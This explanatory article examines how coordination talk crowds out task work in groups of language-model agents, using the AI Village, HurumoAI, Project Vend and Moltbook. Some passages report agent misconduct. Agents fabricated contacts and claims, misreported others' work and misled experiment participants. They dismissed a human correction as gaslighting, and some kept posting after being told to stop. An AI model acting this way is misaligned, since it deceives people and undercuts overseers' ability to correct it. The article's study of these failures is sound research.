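# Planning and discussion crowding out action in groups of language-model agents

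## What is an agent group, and when does talk crowd out action?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that runs in a loop. It reads a description of its situation, chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. An agent group is several agents that share a goal or a workspace and can message each other. Developers build groups because several agents can work in parallel, check each other's work and together handle more information than fits into one model's input. But a group also has to coordinate, and some groups spend so much time on plans, trackers, status updates and discussion that they make no progress on the task.

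Much of the field evidence comes from the AI Village, which the charity AI Digest has run since April 2025. Binksmith describes the setup in *How the AI Village works*. Each agent has its own Linux computer with internet access, an email account and a place in a group chat. Staff post a goal, usually a new one each Monday, and then mostly let the agents work on their own, sending perhaps one to four steering messages a week. In the first months, human viewers could also write in the chat. The Village began with four agents running for two hours a day. It had grown to 27 agents running for eight hours a day by the time of Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an outside observer's account from 2026.

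### One action per turn

A model's scaffold is the software around it that supplies its prompt, memory and tools and controls when it runs. At each turn, the Village's scaffold assembles a prompt from a description of the agent's situation and tools, a reminder of the goal, the agent's memory file, the latest chat messages, and the agent's own recent actions with the reasoning behind them. The model responds with a tool call, which is an action it takes through software, such as clicking at given coordinates, typing text, running a command or sending a chat message. The server executes the call, takes a screenshot and adds it to the next prompt.

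Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) write the same loop as three equations in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. With *h* for the history so far, the agent picks an action *a* = π(*h*), the environment returns an observation *o* = E(*a*), and the pair (*a*, *o*) joins the history from which the agent picks its next action. A model can take in only so much text at once, so the history cannot grow forever. In the Village, the scaffold consolidates the history after 40 actions by prompting the agent to write down whatever it wants to keep, adding the note to the memory file and starting a fresh session. When the file gets too long, the agent condenses it. Agents lose some information in this process, and Binksmith mentions some that forget they have a Twitter account and never tweet again.

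A message counts as an action like any other. Suppose an agent wants to email a possible donor. It clicks "compose", types the address, types the text and clicks "send", which takes four turns if nothing goes wrong. Announcing the email in the chat takes a fifth turn. Logging it in a shared spreadsheet takes several more, since the agent has to open the file, find the cell and type. Not every scaffold works like this. *Project Sid* (2024), an earlier simulation with many agents, used separate modules for chat and for action, so chatting did not have to displace other actions, although generating the messages still cost money.

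### Task actions, coordination actions and crowding out

A task action changes the thing the goal is about, for example by writing code, listing a T-shirt for sale or contacting a donor. A coordination action is a message, plan, tracker, report or review meant to help later task actions. Crowding out happens when coordination actions take up turns or money that would have achieved more if used for task actions. It is much easier to suspect than to establish, because establishing it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

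Whether writing a document counts as work on the task or as coordination depends on the goal. When AI Digest asked the Village in July 2025 to design a benchmark and take it, writing documentation was part of the task, even if two weeks of it (the figure in AI Digest's model-written timeline) seems long. In a fundraiser, similar paperwork would be coordination. Many turns are neither. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks in 2025 failing to list a product in its shop because it kept misclicking, a delay that talk did not cause.

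Crowding out takes at least three forms, which leave different traces. In one, agents write documents that nobody uses. Kozobarich found Village agents writing onboarding guides without pointing newcomers to them, and compiling lessons that other agents later had to learn again. In a log of file activity, this would appear as documents that agents write and never reopen.

In a looping conversation, each message prompts another although the agents decide and do nothing new. This happens easily because the agent loop adds each message to the other agents' next prompts, and they can always choose to reply. For example, two agents can thank each other, confirm the thanks and acknowledge the confirmation, using a turn on each message. The agents read these messages, so counting unopened documents would not detect the problem.

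Preparation can also keep growing, which is harder to recognize because each addition has some use. In Kozobarich's example, the agents had an idea for a scavenger hunt and within five minutes had added an analytics dashboard, environmental data collection and an email fallback. Someone may want metadata about the hunt's locations, and once there is metadata, it is reasonable to want a dashboard. The agents may read every document and settle real questions in discussion and still not hold the hunt.

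### Why planning as such is not the fault

Some tasks are impossible without communication. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) ran teams of coding agents on small programming tasks. For one task, they split the specification of a single function into four parts and distributed them so that no agent had the whole specification. If the agents shared nothing through messages or files, they could only guess at the parts they hadn't been given, however many turns they saved.

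Kim and colleagues compared lone agents with groups on six benchmarks, using models from 2025 and earlier. Having one agent direct the others raised the average score on financial analysis by 80.8% relative to a lone agent, but lowered it by 50.3% on planning tasks in the video game Minecraft. Judging from the execution logs, the difference seems to depend on whether the work can be usefully divided. Agents can research different parts of a financial question at the same time. In Minecraft, a lone agent crafts a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting. The group assigned one agent to research the recipe, which a lookup returns at once, and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third agent's work was necessary. The problem in that case was a plan that split up a task with no useful divisions, and a rule against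 planning would also have lost the gains on the financial tasks.

### A break-even rule

A piece of arithmetic, offered purely as an illustration, shows how much coordination has to deliver. Let a group have *N* turns in total, and let a task turn achieve *v*₀ on average when nobody coordinates. Now the group spends a share *c* of its turns on coordination, and each remaining task turn achieves *v*₁. The group does at least as well as before if

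(1 − *c*) × *N* × *v*₁ ≥ *N* × *v*₀, which means *v*₁ / *v*₀ ≥ 1 / (1 − *c*).

If four agents have 100 turns each and *c* = 0.4, coordination uses 160 of the 400 turns and leaves 240 for the task. To match what the group would have achieved without coordination, each of those 240 turns must achieve on average 400/240, or about 1.67, times as much as a turn would have without it. This multiple rises increasingly fast as *c* grows. It is 1.11 at *c* = 0.1, 2 at *c* = 0.5 and 10 at *c* = 0.9.

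This threshold applies to the average over the whole run, so a group can meet it even if its latest messages are wasted. With 240 task turns left, spending one on coordination leaves 239, and each of those must become about 0.4% more productive to make up for the lost turn. An early message that stops two agents from building the same website probably gains many times that much, but a fifth status update in one afternoon probably gains less than it needs to.

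The rule assumes that a group's total achievement is the sum of what its individual turns achieve. This works well enough for duplicated effort. If four uncoordinated agents all did the same job, their 400 turns would yield only what 100 could, and a plan that split the work properly could make each task turn worth four times as much, far above the 1.67 required. The rule works badly when unfinished work is worth nothing. A donation page that is nine tenths finished collects no money, so all the value comes from the last few turns. The rule also works badly when steps must follow one another, because three agents may have nothing to do until the fourth finishes. Talking while they wait costs money but displaces no task actions.

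### What can be counted

Turns are the obvious unit for estimating *c*, and AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* lists about 123,000 chat messages and 1.14 million turns of computer use. Messages make up roughly a tenth of the total, but that fraction is not an estimate of *c*, because the computer turns include every click on a tracker or a plan, and some of the messages came from humans. Estimating *c* would require sorting the turns by purpose, which is a judgement call for the borderline documents discussed above.

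Prices and counts of tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, both allow comparisons across different scaffolds. The programmer Simon Willison quotes figures from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, that single agents use about four times as many tokens as ordinary chats and multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many. By that account, a group uses nearly four times as many tokens as a lone agent, and the added expense can be worthwhile if the task is valuable enough. Not all of the extra is talk, since Kim and colleagues measured an overhead of 58% over a lone agent even for groups whose members never exchanged messages with one another.

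The choice of denominator also matters, because tokens per agent can fall while total tokens rise. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of agents that build web applications, this happened as groups grew to about eight members. Beyond that size, both figures rose.

Whether anyone later opens a document is the closest measure of its usefulness. Destefanis and Aste logged every message, file write and file read in 1,902 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, along with the time and estimated token use of each. In principle, these logs show which documents nobody uses, but the reads also need sorting. Teams of eight on the divided specification averaged 38.8 file reads per run, and only about fifteen of those were of files in their own workspace. In most of the others, agents opened the reference solution, the hidden tests or files from other runs.

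Message counts are easy to collect but can mislead. Destefanis and Aste found that runs that pass the same tests can differ severalfold in the number of messages sent. When eight agents shared a specification with only four parts, the four who held no part sent 62% of the messages, because they had to ask the others for everything. Those messages used tokens, but the agents sending them had little task work to neglect. A low count can also mislead. On a task where each agent wrote one stage of a processing chain, requiring all coordination to go through files reduced messaging but raised the number of tokens the agents wrote, by about 10% in teams of eight. Comparisons between models need the same caution. In *The AI Village in Numbers*, Tekofsky attributes differences in how much the models talk in the Village mostly to the scaffold and to how fast each provider's service responds.

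### The Village as evidence

Kozobarich describes the Village as closer to a field site than to an experiment, and Tekofsky calls its events existence proofs. They show that a behaviour can occur, but not how often it would occur in another group or what caused it.

A large part of the difficulty is that the Village has generally run only one instance of each model, with one memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded repeated interface errors in its memory and came to expect that its next misclick would also be a system fault. A fresh copy of the model might have behaved quite differently, but nobody ran one alongside it. AI Digest did run a second Claude Opus 4.5 in another scaffold for four months and noticed no major difference in competence. That impression is mildly reassuring about the scaffold, at least for that model, but no measurement backs it.

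Comparisons over time are also difficult because AI Digest changed the prompts, tools and memory system, and the models changed even more. Tekofsky reports that o3, which joined in April 2025, regularly dropped its assigned goals to work on spreadsheets, while GPT-5.2 had not done so by the end of that year. The written record needs checking too. AI Digest warns that agents misreport what happened, and the language model that writes the daily summaries does not see inside the computer sessions, where most task actions take place.

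The most useful comparison would be a single agent given the same goal and budget as the group. Tekofsky mentions a few runs in which one agent pursued a Village goal alone, and says it was typically about as effective as the whole Village. If that holds up, the other agents' turns added very little. But she gives no figures for these runs, and they can't separate the harm done by talk from the harm done by, say, one unreliable agent.

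## What did agent groups left to run in the open spend their time on?

The AI Village's first goal, in spring 2025, was for its agents to choose a charity and raise money for it. Tekofsky reports in *Season 1 Recap* that they raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium in 30 days. She also reports that they often spent much of their time writing Google Docs, progress trackers and insight reports, until staff had to urge them to do something else.

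Staff replaced weaker models as newer ones came out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the only model to stay for all 30 days, set up the first donation page and a Twitter account, sent a press release and held a public question-and-answer session. The agents had agreed to divide the social media platforms among themselves, but only Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept a campaign going. The agents also duplicated each other's work tracking how much the group had raised.

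GPT-4.1, which joined on the twelfth day, is the clearest case of useless paperwork. It wrote many Google Docs that nobody ended up using, took on jobs such as creating a Twitter account and then dropped them, and wrote incorrect reports about what the other agents were doing. Staff eventually prompted it to go to sleep, evidently because they thought the group was better off with it idle.

It is harder to tell how much money the charities lost because of the paperwork. Tekofsky found that even when the agents stopped writing documents, they were easily distracted by viewers' requests or didn't know which actions would serve their aims. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted a thank-you email to donors, had no address to send it to, and made one up. A human had to point out that debugging would not get the email delivered. If the agents would have used the extra turns this way, a turn spent on a tracker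 displaced very little useful work. In the break-even rule, this means *v*₀ was low and coordination did not have to achieve much to be worthwhile, though a second tracker of the same donations probably still achieved too little.

### How much of the time went on documents?

Tekofsky's "much of their time" is an impression. The season produced 60 hours of footage on five channels. Staff used automatic tools to summarize it and drew general patterns from the summaries.

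A remark by a staff member named Adam comes closer to an estimate. AI Digest's *Holiday*, a page on the days after the fundraiser, quotes him telling the agents that whenever he checked on them, "at least 3 out of the 4 of you are writing Google Docs", usually while stuck trying to share or open them. If that were the share of turns spent on documents, *c* would be about 0.75, and each remaining turn would have to achieve four times as much as it would have without the documents to make up for the lost turns. But Adam was describing casual visits, some of the documents may have been drafts of things the agents meant to publish, and part of the time went on file permissions, a separate problem.

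Staff had given the agents a holiday and told them to do whatever they liked, so the 160-sentence science fiction story they wrote doesn't count as stalling. On the third day they chose their own goal, to write an interactive story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. The repeated status updates came after that choice. According to the page's summary, a viewer had to tell GPT-4.1 several times to stop repeating updates and work on the story. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that summary, and AI Digest warns that it may contain inaccuracies, but a later staff post also recalls that GPT-4.1 "kept looping" in 2025.

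Chat statistics are limited evidence of how agents spent their time. Tekofsky's *The AI Village in Numbers*, from September 2025, counted the words and messages of 12 agents that had each run for between 2 and 286 hours. Gemini 2.5 Pro had sent the most messages. GPT-4.1 was the chattiest agent apart from o4-mini, which ran for only two hours, and it also wrote the longest messages by a noticeable margin. The speed of a provider's service can inflate the number of messages per hour, but it doesn't obviously explain their length. These counts cover only the chat, so they leave out both an unused 20-page document and an email to a donor.

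### The contact list that did not exist

The agents needed people to invite to their event. o3 hallucinated a list of 93 contacts, and the other agents came to believe in it too. Tekofsky attributes the spread to sycophantic agreement and estimates that it took up more than eight hours of every agent's time. The Village was then running for two hours a day, so that is at least four days of sessions. A list of 93 people would have nearly filled an event for 100, which may be part of why the agents were reluctant to give it up.

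The contact list was a different kind of failure from GPT-4.1's documents, because the goal required contacting guests and sharing a contact list normally saves time. Working in a group meant that o3's error wasted everyone's time instead of only its own. Staff later saw the chat help when agents competed to play the most games in a week. Agents announced in the chat which games they were beating, others switched to those games, and the ones that switched scored higher than they would have alone. In reruns where the agents could not share information in the chat, they stuck with the first game they had landed on.

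In the interview *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, Tekofsky describes putting the question to several models in a side village where none of them had memories. Of all the models, o3 was the most likely to fall back quickly on made-up placeholder data, which suggests that its inventions were not just an accident of accumulated memory. In the Village, it would then forget that the data was fake. Staff removed o3 after months of this.

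Kozobarich describes what may be the same episode. The agents spent a day searching for a document they had hallucinated, and when humans told them it did not exist, they interpreted the correction as gaslighting. Their logs showed a long search, which they took as evidence that the document was real.

### Records that later agents did not open

A copy of Claude Opus 4.5 later included that search in a history of the Village, describing it as a formative moment when the agents chose to trust their own experience over what those in authority told them. Besides histories, onboarding guides and lessons, Kozobarich found agents leaving personal essays, handoff notes and poems for later versions of themselves.

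Writing such histories can be useful, since a note stored elsewhere could preserve what an agent's memory file drops. But a note justifies the turns spent on it only if some agent later opens it, and Kozobarich found that the Village's agents mostly failed to return to their records. As an outsider, Kozobarich is more independent than the staff, but she does not report how many documents the agents wrote or how often they opened them.

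Difficulty finding the right file cannot be the whole explanation, because the agents have a tool for searching the Village's history. Binksmith explains that an agent asks a question about a range of dates, and another model answers it using the full chat transcript for those dates. Kozobarich reports that even with this tool, the past did not become part of the agents' working knowledge. Consulting the record does not guarantee usefulness either. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, describes GPT-5.4 monitoring the Village through repeated history searches, and compares this to refreshing a mailbox so that nobody assigns you new work.

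Kozobarich compares the Village with TerraLingua, a study that placed agents in a simulated world where they could leave written artifacts behind. When agents read, modified and recombined the artifacts, information became more stable across agents and over time. Artifacts that later agents didn't use had little effect. In one condition, where the researchers encouraged agents to be more creative, the agents made more artifacts at first but put less effort into moving around and gathering resources, and their society became less stable. This is close to crowding out in the strict sense, because the researchers changed what the agents were encouraged to do and the basic work suffered. However, the simulated agents must gather resources for their society to last, and Village agents don't.

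More reading would not solve everything, because some records are wrong. An agent that opened the history about the missing document would come away believing that humans had denied something real. As o3's contact list showed, a wrong record that agents read can waste many more turns than an unread one, which wastes only the turns spent writing it.

### What the groups achieved, and with whose help

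The Village's results look modest compared with all this writing, and humans contributed to each of them in different ways. The table draws on Tekofsky's accounts, except for the last row, which comes from a goal page.

| Goal | Result | What humans contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Fundraiser, spring 2025 | $1,984 | Viewers helped and distracted agents in the chat; people following the project gave most of the money |
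| Story event, 2025 | 23 people in Dolores Park, San Francisco | Viewers could still write in the chat |
| Merchandise shops, 2025 | About $200 in sales | Staff closed the chat to viewers partway through; viewers were often the customers |
| Experiment on human participants, 2025 | 39 participants, no control condition | Staff stopped agents from misleading participants about payment and ethics approval |
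| Blogging on Substack, late 2025 | 98 subscribers in a week for the most popular blog | Viewers were often the readers |
| Fundraiser, 2026 | $510 | Viewers could not write in the chat, and fewer people followed along |
| Showcase event, June 2026 | 15 people at a venue in San Francisco | An experienced organizer worked with the agents for a week and had $1,000 to spend |

Tekofsky counts the merchandise sales among the later achievements of 2025, which she describes as almost fully autonomous. But according to her own chronology, viewers were in the chat for the first part of the merchandise competition, and Binksmith says the chat stayed open until August. The $200 is therefore not clear evidence of what the agents could do on their own.

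The totals from the two fundraisers seem to be a poor measure of how the agents spent their time. The 2026 agents were far more capable than the 2025 agents but raised about a quarter as much, which Tekofsky attributes mainly to humans being less excited to follow the project. If donations depend mostly on the size of the audience, neither the $1,984 raised in 2025 nor a larger sum would show that the trackers the agents made that year were harmless.

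A count of task actions would have its own problem, because it would include actions that were not worth taking. In late 2025, Claude agents attempted to send about 300 emails to promote two projects, a tool for checking eligibility for benefits and a web game. Only dozens arrived, because the rest went to addresses that did not exist, and most of the 300 contained fabricated claims, such as partnerships with charities. These emails count as task actions under the definitions used here, but working on almost any spreadsheet would have been a better use of those turns.

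### Two rooms in June 2026

By mid-2026, staff usually divided the agents into two chat rooms, one for the most capable model from each leading developer and one for the rest. AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026) covers a week in which the rooms had different goals. In the message that opened the week, staff asked the first room, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6, to organize an event in San Francisco that humans could attend. According to the page's machine-written summary, the second room's instruction was just "Surprise each other!"

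The agents in the first room wrote a lot of paperwork. On the first day, GPT-5.5 made roughly twenty additions to the shared repository, covering the running order, logistics, food, volunteers and a ranking of journalists. The human organizer, Larissa Schiavo, asked the agents to remove the duplication, and they cut the material down to one document. Claude Fable 5, which joined on the second day, then went through everything as a shy guest with no technical background. It found a schedule with outdated times, a station where a guest would get stuck and a broken web page. The agents fixed these by the end of the day. On the night of the event, Schiavo asked the agents to put instructions for running the show at the top of her to-do list, and worked from them.

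These documents resemble the ones GPT-4.1 wrote in 2025, with the obvious difference that somebody needed them. Schiavo signed the lease, did the shopping and was in the room in person, and she could not work from the agents' memory files. Her complaints also gave the agents a reason to delete things. Her involvement may not explain the whole improvement, since the models were also a year newer. The venue did not fill despite the good paperwork, as more than 70 people had registered and 15 came.

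In the second room, the agents built a gallery of web pages documenting the event as it happened, which had reached 253 pages by closing time. The agents had been told to surprise each other and had no other task, so web pages were a reasonable thing to make. DeepSeek-V3.2's monitoring updates, posted about every two minutes throughout the event, were harder to justify. When an automatic prompt told it to stop and take productive action, it paused for eight minutes and then resumed posting. These figures come from a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which AI Digest says may contain inaccuracies.

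The same agent had done something similar before. According to AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire*, whose profile of the agent is also machine-written, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote background programs during a forecasting project that would start work within five seconds of GPT-5 posting the link to a tracker. GPT-5 never posted the link. DeepSeek-V3.2 spent its turns preparing to respond to GPT-5's coordination, and neither agent's effort contributed to the task.

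### Moltbook

The Village's agents have also found places to talk to outside agents. They aimed most of their promotion for the 2026 fundraiser at other AIs, even though AIs were unlikely to donate. ClawPrint, a blogging platform for agents, has 37 writers, and Claude Opus wrote all but 190 of its 187,460 comments.

The best-known platform of this kind is Moltbook, which opened in January 2026. It works like Reddit, except that only agents may post, comment and vote. The agents belong to thousands of different users and mostly run on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that lets them manage files, run code and control a browser on the user's machine. Nobody gives them a common goal, so Moltbook is a test of whether agents that meet in a discussion will start working together unprompted, which is slightly different from what the Village tests.

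Yee and Sharma (2026), in *Molt Dynamics*, looked for collaborations in a public archive covering the site's first three weeks and 90,704 active agents. Among 60,045 threads on technical topics, they counted a thread as a collaboration if it had at least three agents and five comments, lasted at least 30 minutes, and contained words such as "bug", "code" or "fix". Only 164 threads (0.27%) qualified.

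Yee and Sharma then gave each thread a quality score between 0 and 1. Code counted for 0.30 of the score, the length and technical vocabulary of the comments for 0.30, tests for 0.20 and valid code syntax for 0.20. Eleven of the 164 threads, or 6.7%, reached the 0.5 they defined as success. The figure would have been 12.8% with a threshold of 0.4 and 3.0% with 0.6. The collaborations scored 0.88 standard deviations lower than comparable threads with fewer than three participants, a large difference.

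The score does not measure whether anyone solved a problem, so this is not proof that agents talk instead of solving problems. A thread could reach 0.5 by including valid code that fixed nothing, while a thread in which one agent correctly told another to restart a server would probably fall short because it contains no code. The score may also penalize conversation itself, since it uses the average length of comments, which a few short replies would lower. If an agent took the advice and repaired something on its owner's computer, the archive would not show it.

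Yee and Sharma also note that long-lasting threads with many agents may concern harder problems, in which case they would score lower even if the discussion did no harm. Among the collaborations, however, successful threads had more agents on average (21) than unsuccessful ones (9.4). Larger groups may work better, or a thread with more agents may just be more likely to include one that posts code.

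Yee and Sharma classed 93.5% of the agents as peripheral, meaning that they hardly interacted with the others. Ming Li, a computer scientist interviewed in Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams*, found that votes and comments did not change how the agents behaved. If so, many threads that look like discussions may be closer to a series of separate statements.

It is also unclear how much of the behaviour came from the agents themselves. Yee and Sharma describe the platform as running without human participation, but Michael Riegler, who helped build the archive they used, told Science News that humans were trying to manipulate the bots and that many agents had instructions to scam or hack others. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites an analysis in which activity peaks during North American and European business hours, which suggests that people often trigger the posts.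 *MoltNet* (2026) cites another analysis, which used the timing of posts to separate human-influenced from autonomous activity and traced many of the site's viral phenomena to humans. If an owner sent an agent to Moltbook to post, posting was its task, and it may have had no other work for the talk to crowd out.

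## Why do some agent conversations continue when nothing is being done?

Chatbots had trouble ending conversations with each other well before anyone built a social network for them. *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) paired two copies of gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model. One played a user giving instructions, such as a stock trader who wants a trading bot. The other played an assistant carrying them out, such as a Python programmer. They worked only by exchanging messages, so writing the bot's code in a message counted as doing the task.

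The assistant sometimes answered an instruction with "I will..." and never followed up. In other conversations, the two agents thanked each other or said goodbye over and over. Some pairs seemed aware that they were in a loop but still could not get out. *Under the Surface* (2024), which analyses conversations from the same framework, reports that messages that departed from the required format were often apologies or empty praise.

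Li and colleagues dealt with this with both prompts and software. They told the assistant to begin each answer with "Solution:", which makes it awkward to reply with only a promise, and to end it with "Next request", so that only the user could declare the work finished. They told the user to reply with one special word when the task was complete, and the software ended the conversation when that word appeared. The software also ended any conversation that reached 40 messages or in which the user gave no instruction for three rounds.

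Conversations under these rules were often productive. Human raters preferred the pair's solution to a single answer from gpt-3.5-turbo in 76.3% of votes, and preferred the single answer in 10.4%. The comparison probably overstates the pair's advantage, because GPT-4, a stronger model, condensed each conversation into the solution the raters saw.

### The HurumoAI offsite

In the summer of 2025, the journalist Evan Ratliff set up HurumoAI, a start-up staffed by agents, and documented it in his podcast. He and a technical adviser built five agents on Lindy, a commercial platform where an event such as an incoming email starts an agent. Kyle was the chief executive, Megan worked in marketing, Ash in product development, Jennifer in human resources and Tyler in sales. The agents could email each other and chat on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

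In Shell Game's *Episode 2* (2025), Ratliff asked the agents on Slack about their weekend. Several described hikes they could not have taken, and Ratliff joked that it sounded like an offsite in the making. The agents took the joke as a real plan and proposed routes, a poll on dates and a shared document. Ratliff asked Kyle for a spreadsheet of the options, hoping a definite job for one agent would quiet the others. Kyle agreed, and Tyler began asking how the spreadsheet was coming along. Kyle never produced it, because Ratliff had forgotten to give the agents the ability to make spreadsheets.

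Ratliff then logged off. When he came back two hours later, the agents had exchanged more than 150 messages about the offsite, some of them several paragraphs long. When he asked them to stop, they replied that they had noticed his request, and one offered to help with logistics. He had set them up to respond to any incoming message, so his request led to more messages.

Accounts differ on how the conversation ended. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*, writes that the agents used up $30 of credit before Ratliff shut them down. Ratliff says in his podcast that the agents fell silent, and that he then checked the Lindy account and found they had used up the $30 he had loaded onto it. Science News, which spoke to him, also reports that the conversation stopped when the credit ran out. Ratliff's account is the better source, and in it his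 attempts to intervene had failed.

The offsite probably displaced little work, since HurumoAI was still testing its agents and had not settled on a product. But it cost money, and so did the agents' polite replies to spam. Sometimes the agents replied to their own messages. Rock-Torcivia reports that Jennifer sent a human intern 11 Slack messages in one minute, repeatedly asking how things were going.

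Yet Ratliff also found that the agents generally could not keep up ongoing work without constant prompting from a human. Agents could both chat endlessly and stall on their work if they run only when something triggers them. A message in a channel triggers the next agent, so the conversation continues, but work on a half-finished document stops until someone writes to an agent about it.

### What happened when Ratliff capped the turns

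Ratliff's adviser wrote a script for holding meetings. Ratliff gave it a topic, a list of attendees and a number of turns. The script loaded the agents' memories, made them speak one at a time and ended the meeting when the turns ran out. It then added a summary to their memories. Ratliff could also tell the agents to wrap up before the limit, so that they did not stop in the middle of an idea.

The agents needed a dozen meetings to come up with a logo, a chameleon inside a brain. They also wrote a specification for the company's website that Ratliff was happy with. The cap limited how much they could say, but they still wasted turns complimenting each other's ideas or their own.

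An eight-turn meeting with four agents cost about 40 cents, or 5 cents per turn if eight was the total number of turns. The offsite cost up to 20 cents per message ($30 divided by at least 150 messages). The script's turn-taking may account for some of the saving, because on Slack each message could trigger all the other agents at once. However, the $30 may have paid for other activity too, such as the replies to spam.

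Besides capping the turns, the script fixed the speaking order, gave each meeting a topic and relied on a human to start it. Any of these other features might have prevented another offsite, so the case is weak evidence of how well a cap would work alone.

### Project Vend's manager

Ratliff's agents were colleagues chatting in a social channel, whereas Anthropic connected two agents specifically to make one of them better at its job. In Project Vend, an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It worked alone in the first phase and lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the company switched from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius reported back in a Slack channel for the two agents.

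Staff sometimes woke up to find that two agents, Cash and Claudius, had been chatting all night and had drifted from business to "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, Cash announced an "ultimate final achievement" after 12 hours and 47 minutes, and Claudius replied with an "ultimate final confirmation" that included statistics about the achievement. Both agents were declaring the work finished, but apparently the software wasn't set up to end the conversation when they did.

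The subject matter probably came from the model. Anthropic points to its earlier observation of a "spiritual bliss attractor state", which its researcher Kyle Fish describes in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. When two models were free to discuss anything, they started with their own consciousness and moved on to increasingly euphoric philosophy. HurumoAI's agents, at least some of which ran on OpenAI's models, talked about hiking and also had trouble stopping.

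A snack shop in an office presumably has few customers at night, so these chats may have wasted tokens without taking time from sales. Cash was also of doubtful value as a manager. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic thinks Cash may even have been a hindrance, and notes that it ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

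The shop nevertheless began to make money. Anthropic counts required procedures among its most effective changes. Claudius had to use its research tools to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. It could also now browse suppliers' websites, always see what it had paid for its stock, and collect payment before ordering. Its quotes had higher prices and longer waits, but they were more realistic. These checks also took up turns, so it would have been a mistake to cut every step before a sale.

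Anthropic eventually curbed the overnight rambling with "more aggressive prompting". It does not quote the prompts, and it was also changing the models and tools at the time, so it is unclear how much the prompts contributed.

### How one message leads to another

A conversation can keep going even if each reply seems reasonable at the time. When an agent posts a message in a channel, the scaffold runs every agent that receives it. A language model produces some output whenever it runs, and unless the scaffold gives it a way to decline, that output goes into the channel as a reply. The reply then triggers the other agents, including the one that posted first.

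Giving agents a way to decline does not always stop them from replying. Ratliff's email set-up included a step where an agent could decide to do nothing, but his agents still answered spam. Training models on which replies people prefer may contribute, if it makes them treat every message as a request for help.

Repetition can then sustain itself. A language model continues the text it is given, so if the last thirty messages are all enthusiastic replies about hiking, another one is a likely continuation. This explanation is based on how the models work, and neither Ratliff nor Anthropic tested it. Ratliff saw something similar in Kyle's memory, where every boast about working hard added a line describing Kyle as a hard worker. Megan and Tyler's shared model and settings probably also contributed, because the two often gave nearly identical answers, and the second reply then made the conversation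 longer without adding information.

If the software has no rule for ending a conversation, an agent replies to a goodbye as it would to any other message, whereas two people would both leave. One taxonomy of failures in agent groups lists missed termination as a separate category.

### The arithmetic of replies

To see how much a habit of replying matters, let each message trigger *R* replies on average. One opening message leads to *R* replies, these lead to *R*² further replies, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the expected total, including the opening message, is

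1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1 / (1 − *R*).

This gives 2 messages at *R* = 0.5, 10 at *R* = 0.9 and 100 at *R* = 0.99. At *R* = 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and only something outside the conversation, such as an empty account, can be relied on to end it.

A conversation is much less likely to die out when more agents share the channel. If *n* agents see every message and each replies to the others' messages with probability *p*, the average number of replies per message is *R* = (*n* − 1) × *p*. Two agents with *p* = 0.9 produce ten messages on average and then stop. With five agents and the same *p*, *R* is 3.6 and the number of messages grows rapidly. A conversation among five agents dies out on its own only if *p* is below 0.25, which means each agent ignores more than three out of four messages. A model that seems only slightly too talkative in a test with one partner could therefore be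 unmanageable in a team.

The pace of the messages about the offsite is more informative about *R* than their number, which doesn't give a value because the conversation stopped when the money ran out. At *R* = 2, one remark leads to 255 messages within seven rounds of replies, or seven minutes if each round takes a minute. HurumoAI's agents took two hours to write somewhat more than 150 messages, so *R* was probably closer to 1. Some agents may have stayed silent at times, or answered several messages with one reply.

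Ratliff's requests to stop are consistent with this explanation, because each request is itself another message. Unless its content makes the agents less likely to reply, it starts a new chain as long as any other. In practice, *R* also varies during a conversation. It rises when an agent asks a named colleague a question, and it should fall once the question is settled.

Long conversations also become more expensive per message. If an agent rereads everything before writing, message number *k* requires reading the *k* − 1 messages before it. For 150 messages of 100 tokens each, the input comes to

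100 × (0 + 1 + … + 149) = 100 × 11,175,

or about 1.1 million tokens, to produce only 15,000 tokens of conversation. Doubling the length to 300 messages roughly quadruples the input, to 4.5 million tokens. Li and colleagues gave this quadratic growth as a reason for their limit of 40 messages. At that length the input is 78,000 tokens, or 7% of the input for 150 messages. A scaffold that shows agents only the latest messages, as the AI Village's does, avoids most of the growth, but its agents are then more likely to reopen questions they have already settled.

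### Do longer discussions get worse?

Long discussions can lead to worse results even when agents are working on a real problem rather than endlessly thanking each other. In Becker's (2024) *Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational Task-Solving*, agents with different expert roles discussed tasks such as translation, summarization and question answering until they reached a decision. They often agreed within the first two turns. When discussions ran longer, results got worse on every task except strategic questions, where the additional reasoning steps helped. Becker calls the decline problem drift, because the agents gradually stray from the task's requirements, and recommends short discussions.

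However, the agents also talked for longer about harder examples, so some of the decline may be due to that difficulty rather than the length of the discussion.

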